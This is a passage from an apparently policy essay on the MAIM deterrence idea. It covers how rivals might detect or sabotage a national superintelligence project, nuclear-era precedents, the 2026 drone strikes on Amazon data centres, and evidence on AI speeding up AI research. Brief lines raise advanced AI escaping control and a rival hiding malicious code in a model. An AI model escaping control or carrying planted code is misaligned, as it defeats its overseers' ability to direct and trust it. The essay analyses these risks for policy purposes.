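In one real case, the atomic bomb project, Soviet intelligence knew about a secret crash programme for years. In 1941, sources in Britain told Moscow about plans for a uranium bomb. The following year, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a weapon. At Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall each passed on details of the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other, so Moscow could compare their reports.

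Germany and Japan learned little about the Manhattan Project, although Oak Ridge, Tennessee, grew from farmland into a town of 75,000 people in three years. Neither country had reconnaissance aircraft over Tennessee or a spy like Fuchs. Their scientists had also concluded that nobody could build a bomb during the war. Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent of a group of German physicists held by the British, at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

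Satellites would now reveal a site like Oak Ridge within days, so a national project could not hide its buildings as Groves did. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project also suggests that a few well-placed people can reveal a project's purpose and progress. China has more ways to get this information than Stalin had, since hackers can copy files without recruiting a physicist.

But even good spies worked slowly. Fuchs lost touch with his Soviet courier when he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, and they did not meet again until February 1945. Moscow could tolerate a six-month gap in a project that took years, but a recursion might begin and end in that time. Soviet leaders also doubted what they were told. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected that some of the intelligence was a trick, and Stalin gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union saw the Manhattan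 Project in time to copy it, but seeing it in time to stop it would have been much harder.

### What would settle the question

Governments could measure some of this now by comparing their past estimates of rival models, starting with R1, with what the developers later disclosed. A recursion lasting months would be fairly easy to catch if agencies usually recognised an important advance within a few weeks, but not if they usually took half a year.

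They could also test concealment by having one agency hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents and asking another to find it, first with only satellites and spies, then with access to the power grid as well. Parshall could find no public data for the grid methods from the type of meter utilities use where power lines leave a substation, but a single utility could supply it. A frontier-scale training run across many sites would show how much efficiency developers lose by splitting up the work, and whether outside analysts recognise it as one run.

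It is harder to predict how long a recursion would last. The best evidence would come from the laboratories' records of how much faster their software improves as AI takes over more of the research, with the number of chips held constant. If each step towards full automation brought only a modest gain, the recursion would seem likely to last months or years. If the gains grew sharply with each step, it might be too short for rivals to notice in time, and they would have to rely on signs that appear before it starts.

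## Whether a rival would attack, and whether an attack would work

A government that spotted a rival's national project in time would still have to decide whether to attack it. Supporters of MAIM expect states to sabotage any bid for dominance. Several critics accept that other states would fear the project, but doubt that they would attack it or that an attack would stop it for long.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

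In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that they think make nuclear deterrence work, and judged that MAIM lacks four and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September that this was the wrong test because MAIM relies on stopping a project early rather than on retaliating, so the saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who was responsible.

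That reply deals with some of the seven points much better than others:

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's doubt about MAIM | Does the reply answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line, the launch of missiles | AI improves in small steps, with no equivalent of a launch | Partly, since vague threats can also deter |
| Early sight of an attack | A project may be secret or hard to judge | No, because acting first takes better information |
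| A known attacker | AI could imitate another country's methods | Mostly, since a saboteur only needs to know whose project it is |
| Weapons that survive a first strike | Nobody knows what future AI attacks could disable | Mostly, since MAIM does not wait for a first strike |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild | No |
| Weapons that stay under control | Advanced AI might escape control | It needs no answer, because this gives rivals another reason to attack |
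| Shared understanding of the rules | Governments have not adopted MAIM's logic | Partly, since understanding can grow |

The strongest remaining doubts are about information and effectiveness. A country that waits for a nuclear attack before responding knows when one has happened, but a country that acts first has to rely on a forecast of what its rival is about to build. Acting first also does not make sabotage more reliable.

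The reply is stronger on red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and that no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones. Nobody knows exactly what they would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it were sure that none would be shot down.

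In both examples, though, the threat is against something everyone already regards as hostile. Under MAIM, states would threaten to attack over research that companies do openly and governments encourage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the threat would work only if people started seeing a frontier training run as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted nuclear deterrence after seeing what atomic bombs did to two cities, and there has been no comparable demonstration of a superintelligence's military power.

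The reply also leaves out the possibility that the country under attack could retaliate. MAIM may not rely on retaliation, but a rival would still have to consider it before acting.

Wildeford and Delaney suggest a closer nuclear parallel in a footnote. For countries outside the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, the red line is building a bomb rather than launching one. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. If this parallel is right, past attempts to keep countries from getting the bomb are better evidence about MAIM than the Cold War standoff is.

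### Whether the threat would deter

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, doubted that even a believable threat would stop a project. They argued that halting a programme would be about as bad for a state as being attacked, because it would lose the programme either way, and that if it carried on it would at least have a chance of succeeding.

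Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a government, the project costs 10, and rivals have an 80% chance of stopping it. Giving up is worth 0 and carrying on is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, so the government carries on even though the project will probably fail. To deter the government, an attack would have to do more than 12.5 in harm beyond the loss of the project. If rivals had only a 50% chance of stopping the project, the extra harm would have to exceed 80.

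David Abecassis of MIRI makes a related argument. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that it will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it will be worse off even if it succeeds. Sabotaging an AI project is denial, and Abecassis expects it only to delay a determined state. He therefore thinks MAIM would have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more likely to escalate.

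He accepts that leaders may be more cautious than this kind of arithmetic implies. A government might turn down a gamble that would probably waste a huge investment, even if the possible prize made it worthwhile on average. Leaders could also be less cautious, if they feared that losing the race would mean the end of their state. Private companies complicate this further, because a government afraid of falling behind may let them continue.

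Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. If rivals reserve their most serious threats for the most dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the state has a reason to choose safer methods. That seems plausible as long as a safer method still offers a reasonable chance of success, but a government that thought only a recursion could win would have little reason to switch.

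A better answer to the RAND researchers is that stopping need not be as bad for the United States as being attacked. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own. The United States would then give up its chance of dominance but no longer have to fear China's. If mutual restraint were worth 20 in the example above, it would be better than carrying on, which is worth 10. The threat would therefore work best if China also offered to limit its own AI. Delaney expects the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

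Rehman and his colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state trying to dominate everyone else is the one using coercion. Their argument is reasonable if the project is a bid for dominance, but the attacker would decide whether it is, perhaps from poor intelligence.

The RAND researchers feared that each side would watch the other obsessively and might attack too early. Mazarr quotes them as calling the result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger. They are partly right, but a government that had already prepared its sabotage and said it was willing to use it would find it easier to act on a false alarm.

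According to Mazarr, a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. Both states would therefore have a reason to hurry.

### Which country would strike

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which a state might go to war over AGI. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

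The second finding reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which a lagging China attacks a leading United States. One possible reason is that only a state with AGI knows what the technology can do. The leader might also expect to do better in any war that followed. A successful US project could therefore tempt Washington to attack China. Harris and Harris recommended something close to this when they proposed disrupting Chinese AI from the project's first day.

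The RAND framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well an attack or other preventive measure would work
- how much it would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

The danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. Clark concludes that explaining powerful AI to politicians could make war more likely. Aschenbrenner's essays and *Superintelligence Strategy* try to persuade governments that superintelligence could be decisive, so both could add to the danger they describe.

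Burdette and Demelash also disagree with MAIM about whether states should protect their AI projects. The RAND version of their work suggests making an attack less attractive with dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead want states to leave their projects exposed.

Delaney puts the probability of the whole MAIM sequence at about one in four. This is compatible with a low probability of war because his second claim, that China would act, covers any sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, including cyberattacks. He multiplies his three probabilities as if they were largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce American response.

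That link could change the result a great deal. If firm American threats cut the chance that China acts from 60% to 40%, and the chance that the United States backs down from 60% to 30%, the probability of the whole sequence would be only 8%. If instead China were confident that Washington would give way, and both chances rose to 80%, it would be 45%.

American officials might also dismiss a real warning as a bluff, since Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" it did not act on. China might hold off because it expected to steal the model and catch up. But if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on American data centres would seem much less extraordinary.

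Russia might have more reason than China to attack, since Russia has little chance of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. An agreement between the United States and China would not necessarily remove this danger.

Americans have begun to discuss attacks of their own. In August 2026 *Superpowers and AGI*, a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Jacob Stokes, recommended that the US government run an exercise on when and how it might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. The report suggested that officials consider measures ranging from diplomacy to strikes on Chinese data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking data centres because of how China might use them in the future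 would be "the height of recklessness".

A think tank's proposal is weak evidence of what a government would do. But it shows that attacks on data centres are now part of ordinary policy debate, which slightly weakens Wildeford and Delaney's objection that such attacks are unthinkable.

### How much delay sabotage could cause

Forms of sabotage vary widely in their effects and risks. Delaney suggests that China could secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. It could also assassinate leading researchers. The most extreme option is a nuclear explosion high above the United States. The resulting electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the continent and set AI back by years, but the explosion would be a nuclear attack on the whole country.

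Ordinary cyberattacks may not cause much delay. Abecassis notes in the MIRI essay that engineers track a model's performance closely during training and can restore an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Malware that destroyed hardware would have to work on several kinds of equipment, often run by different organisations. Once operators noticed the damage, they could stop it spreading by switching off the power. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

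Larsen estimates for the AI Futures Project that a tenfold cut in computing power would make a recursion about six times slower. If the same relationship holds for smaller cuts, losing 11% of the chips would lengthen a six-month recursion by about two and a half weeks. An attacker would have to disable nearly 60% of the chips, and keep them out of action, to double its length.

An attacker could close a single site by damaging its power and cooling equipment, without touching the chips. The $20,000 attack that worried Harris and Harris suggests that this need not cost much. The delay to a national project would depend on whether it had other sites with enough chips to continue.

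Open attacks on many sites would be much harder. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would need far fewer hits if the project were on one large site, as in Harris and Harris's plan. But a missile fired across the Pacific would be alarming even with a conventional warhead, because the defenders could not be sure what it carried until it landed.

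A rival might also make a model useless without stopping its development. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with military decisions. Making the claim would take almost no effort, although the United States might learn to ignore such claims if it repeatedly found no such code.

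Secret sabotage could also make a crisis more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems. Its leaders would then overestimate their strength and might take risks they would otherwise avoid.

In the policy games *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both countries continued, but more slowly. Abecassis, writing for MIRI in April 2025, had not yet seen a game in which cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development altogether.

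Abecassis acknowledges that these games are limited evidence. Their results depend on how quickly the organisers let a damaged project recover. Sabotage that only slowed a project might still be enough for a rival that just needed time to catch up. If sabotage slowed both countries equally, it would give both more time for safety research without letting either gain on the other.

### Attempts to stop other countries' nuclear programmes

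Past attacks on nuclear programmes show what governments have been willing to do, and how little delay they sometimes got for it.

| Case | What happened | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack but did not carry one out | None | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built reactor before it began operating | Disputed | Iraq put much more effort into a secret programme |
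| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | Malware damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz | Estimates run from almost none to two years | Iran replaced the centrifuges and installed thousands more |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Early estimates ran from a few months to two years | Iran restricted inspections, and war resumed in February 2026 |

President Kennedy's officials worried that a nuclear-armed China would be reckless. In 1963 they asked whether Moscow might help stop China from getting the bomb, but Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, and China tested its bomb the following month. Some American analysts had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power. American intelligence had expected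 China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a different plant, so bombing the suspected source might not have prevented the test.

Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor achieved its immediate aim, since Iraq never rebuilt it. But many later analysts thought the reactor was poorly suited to making bombs, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the attack, Saddam Hussein moved Iraq's nuclear work to secret sites and concentrated on enriching uranium. Inspectors learned the size of this programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq was perhaps a few years from a bomb.

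Israel called its attack on Osirak self-defence, much as Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage of a bid for dominance. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Israel suffered few lasting consequences, so the condemnation might not deter another government that felt as threatened.

Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the closest precedent for covert sabotage of a data centre. For months, Iranian engineers did not understand why their centrifuges were failing. But Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, and by 2013 the country had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. A 2015 agreement cut that to about 6,000, removing from use roughly 13 times as many centrifuges as Stuxnet had damaged. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, as MAIM's supporters would hope, though economic sanctions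 probably did more. The United States left the agreement in 2018.

In June 2025, American bombers hit Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, with some of the largest conventional bombs. Being underground did not keep the plant safe from attack, which supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's point about hardening. But afterwards inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to near weapons grade. The equivalent for an AI project would be a hidden copy of the model weights, which is far easier to move than uranium.

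An Israeli strike in 2007 was more successful, destroying a reactor that Syria never rebuilt. It worked partly because so much of the programme depended on one building. An AI project with a single site and no secure copy of its weights elsewhere would have the same weakness.

Iran is the only target in the table that was nearing a bomb when a superpower was ready to attack it. In 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs if enriched further, although American intelligence agencies had not concluded that it had decided to build one. Iraq was years from a bomb when Israel attacked it in 1981. China was weeks from a bomb in September 1964, but the United States did not attack.

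None of these countries had nuclear weapons at the time. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because governments are more willing to attack when they expect to survive the response. As a result, there is almost no evidence about preventive attacks on nuclear-armed states. The nearest case came in 1969, when Soviet officials asked Americans how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier and still had a small arsenal. The Nixon administration made its disapproval clear, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

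A Chinese strike on a US national project would be riskier still, because the United States has far more nuclear weapons than China had in 1969, and probably more than China has now. The precedents therefore make an open attack on American soil look unlikely and covert sabotage much more plausible.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that the stakes would be higher. The United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb because it still had a much larger arsenal, but China might not think it could tolerate an American superintelligence that made China's arsenal useless. This reply depends on China's leaders believing that superintelligence would have this effect, and being confident enough to risk nuclear war over it.

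### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the drones were part of Iran's retaliation against the Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

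Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres meant to keep services running if one group fails. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026), and warned that recovery would be slow because of the physical damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

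Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn notes that the US military uses Amazon's cloud and runs Anthropic's model Claude on it for some intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes disrupted any military work.

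Spreading work over several sites did not keep all of these services running, because the drones hit more than one site. The attacker did not need hypersonic missiles or a direct hit on the chips. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that destroying some of the chillers could take a data centre fully offline. Even an underground site might have vulnerable cooling equipment above ground, because the heat has to go somewhere.

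These attacks are weaker evidence of whether a rival would start a conflict to stop an AI project. Iran was already at war, and it was retaliating rather than trying to prevent superintelligence. The data centres served ordinary customers, and nobody has suggested that they were being used to train a frontier model. They were also outside the United States, and an enemy might consider an American company's property in Bahrain a much safer target than a laboratory in Texas.

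That difference matters for the American companies planning large AI sites in the Gulf. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, suggested that data centres there might need missile defences. Under MAIM, a rival might see such defences as preparation to bid for dominance. After the March attacks, a company could more plausibly describe them as ordinary protection in a dangerous region.

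### How governments could learn more

Governments could measure the likely effect of sabotage without waiting for an attack. A company could switch off one of its data centres without warning the engineers and record how long they took to resume a large training run elsewhere. If they needed only a few days, an attacker would have to disable several sites at once. If they needed six months, a single successful attack could cause the delay Delaney had in mind. Similar tests could show how quickly a company could replace damaged chillers and transformers.

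The exercise CNAS recommends could be more informative if organisers ran it many times with different assumptions. In some games, the players could believe that a recursion would bring a decisive advantage, and in others that it would bring only gradual progress. Organisers could also test Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to attack to protect a monopoly than to prevent one, by having the same players lead in one game and lag in another. But players don't risk their own cities, so the games would be better at revealing confusion and bad plans than at predicting whether leaders would go to war.

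Whether China would risk an attack is the hardest question to test. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis asks why the United States and China have not already tried to stop each other's AI progress by threats or sabotage, beyond American export controls. They may not yet consider the danger serious enough, or they may have carried out attacks that neither side has made public. If Congress funded a national project and China first responded with a private warning that named a specific threshold and offered matching limits on Chinese AI, that would be good evidence for MAIM. If China only spent more on its own laboratories, that would suggest it preferred to race.

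## Whether arriving first would bring lasting dominance

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence first because he thinks it would bring a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect China to sabotage the attempt for the same reason. Without such an advantage, the United States would have much less reason to race and China would have much less reason to sabotage the effort, although China might still fear that the United States would lose control of its AI.

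If arriving first would not bring lasting dominance, the argument for racing would weaken more than the argument that rivals would sabotage the project. Racing is worthwhile only if the advantage is real, but a rival's leaders need only believe in it to have a reason for sabotage. If they did, the United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing an advantage that does not exist and still be attacked for trying.

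### What would have to be true

The first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest only if three conditions held. Its AI would have to improve so quickly that a modest head start became an enormous one. Rivals would have to be unable to catch up by copying or stealing its models. The country would also need weapons that could defeat a nuclear deterrent, since China and Russia could otherwise destroy American cities. Fast enough improvement would make the other two conditions more likely, so someone who gave each condition an even chance would put the chance of all three above the one in eight that would follow if they were independent.

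Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. AI at level 30 might overpower level 15 but not level 29, in which case the size of the lead would matter more than who arrived first. People who favour racing seem instead to picture one level at which AI overpowers everything below it. If every laboratory climbed one level a month, a rival six months behind would stay six levels behind and be safe. If recursive self-improvement then took the leader up a level every two days, the gap would reach 15 levels in under three weeks.

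Even arriving first might not bring military dominance quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends on having large numbers of weapons, such as drones. Robotics has improved more slowly than software, so a country with a brilliant weapon design might have to wait for factories to build it.

### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

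James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. He made the argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. In that chapter, he uses "AGI" for everything from current models to superintelligence.

Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy them even while it is losing. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the thousands of extra American warheads do not change that. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions in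 which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid a stronger one. On this view, even explosive economic growth would not let the United States dictate to China on anything China considered vital.

AI could change this only by enabling either a nearly perfect defence or a surprise attack that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. The attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and destroy them all at about the same time, without a realistic rehearsal. If an attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, the chance of sinking all ten would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and a single surviving submarine could destroy several cities. However, the failures might not be independent, since a new kind of sensor might find all ten submarines or none.

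A missile defence would face many decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Aschenbrenner proposed building thousands of interceptors for each missile, but Fearon points out that a bomb does not have to arrive on a missile. A frightened state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could move their missile submarines into lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. They could protect their command systems against hackers by disconnecting them from other networks and using printed tables of random codes.

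These countermeasures are most convincing if the defender has time to develop them. A new torpedo takes years, while a recursion might last months. But the attacker would also need time to build its sensors, drones and interceptors, and the defender could see some of that work and respond.

Fearon admits that he has no countermeasure for an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he argues that a debate cannot guide policy if it allows any imaginable capability. A government that believed such powers were possible should try to stop all AI research rather than race, because it could not trust even its own leaders with them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat is not necessarily improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is fair, but it supports caution about superintelligence more than it supports racing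 to build it.

Fearon also allows that the first country to use advanced AI well could win smaller contests, which would be a serious but not decisive advantage. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

### Why fear may be enough

A stronger reply to Fearon is that leaders might start a war because they feared losing their deterrent, even if it was safe. Rendall and colleagues make this point about crises. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it actually is.

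Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, because nobody could be confident it would work, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. He proposes making nuclear forces harder to destroy. That would help only if leaders trusted the improvements, and the new weapons might themselves cause alarm.

If Fearon is right, there is much less reason to race. But MAIM's supporters could still be right that China would sabotage an American project, because Chinese leaders may not find his argument convincing.

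### How fast AI is improving

METR publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, they would reach a working month in under ten months and a working year in under two years.

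The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error that large would change the date of any milestone by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the trend.

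These results are much weaker evidence about work that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can easily train models by checking their answers. Choosing which research idea should get a month of a data centre's time is closer to the work that models still do poorly.

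A constant doubling time also isn't evidence of recursive self-improvement, because the doubling time should keep shrinking if AI were increasingly speeding up its own development. In March 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019, and closer to four months for the latest models. Progress has therefore sped up since the early 2020s, but not much in the past two years.

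### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The strongest evidence that AI is accelerating AI research comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

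Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The result is still notable because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, used a simpler figure: Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, provided that each line was as useful and concise as before. That is a big assumption, because AI can easily write more code than a task needs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the conclusion.

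Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

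A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is a much weaker claim than one of an intelligence recursion. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. He and the October report could both be right if research is getting harder and Google DeepMind needs AI's help just to maintain its pace. He may also have described the same facts more enthusiastically to a newspaper.

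In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects AI to be able to do all AI research much sooner than he previously thought. He changed his mind only moderately about whether progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. Many readers of the Anthropic assessment treated these two questions as one.

The second question depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. If a 10% improvement led to a further 8% improvement with the same number of chips, the gains would shrink over time, from 10% to 8% to 6.4% and so on. If it led to a further 12% instead, each gain would be larger than the last. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the view that AI labour would help little because of a shortage of chips for experiments. Such a shortage could still limit progress later, as AI does more of the work.

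The evidence shows that AI is already a useful research assistant, and probably a very useful one at one leading company, but not that research would keep accelerating without people or that the result would be a sudden jump in capability. A government should take the possibility of recursive self-improvement more seriously than it would have a year ago, but it still can't base its plans on the assumption that it will happen.

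### The American lead

Analysts usually measure the AI gap between the United States and China by how many months Chinese models take to match American ones. In January 2026, Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

At METR's doubling rate for task length, a model seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a quarter as long as the leader can. That lead is commercially valuable, but the coalition that defeated Iraq in 1991 had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. AI would have to make military research about 34 times as fast to fit 20 years of ordinary research into seven months. METR estimates that AI makes AI research at Anthropic twice as fast.

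The American lead could be larger than it appears from public models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the ones they sell, and far more computing power to run them. If Anthropic had doubled its pace for a year and Chinese companies had not, the gap would have grown by a year's worth of progress at the old rate. The public models show no sign of a change that large. Chinese companies may have sped up too, or may be learning from American models, or the difference could be hidden inside American laboratories.

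### Copying and theft

A company can learn from a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. In a method called distillation, it sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this in January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are Anthropic's own figures, and they do not show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from copying. DeepSeek has also published original methods that other developers use.

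A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, the highest of which can withstand top-priority operations by a well-resourced state. People in the field generally put AI companies at level two or three, and no fix would get them to level four or five within a few months. This supports the Harrises' warning that China could steal the models, though most of the public evidence that states already steal models comes from unnamed insiders.

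Frequent theft would limit any lead in models. If China could copy the best American model every six months, its own best model would never be more than about six months behind. But China would also need chips to keep improving what it stole. Larsen estimates that a recursion with a tenth of the chips would run about six times slower. If that is right, and China had a tenth of America's chips, it could steal a model on the first day of a recursion and still fall rapidly behind. It would have to keep stealing or sabotaging to stay close.

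Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. A national project that released nothing and guarded its weights well would prevent both distillation and theft of the weights. It would therefore be more likely than today's companies to turn an early lead into a lasting one.

### Whether China is racing

Chinese policy documents are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of new AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no date for building AGI or superintelligence. This fits the strategy that the USCC's researchers described in *Two Loops*, in which China spreads AI through its factories. But in April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so analysts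 on both sides of the debate over whether China is pursuing AGI can cite it.

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to develop superintelligence. But in January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his company's computing power, while American companies could devote far more to research.

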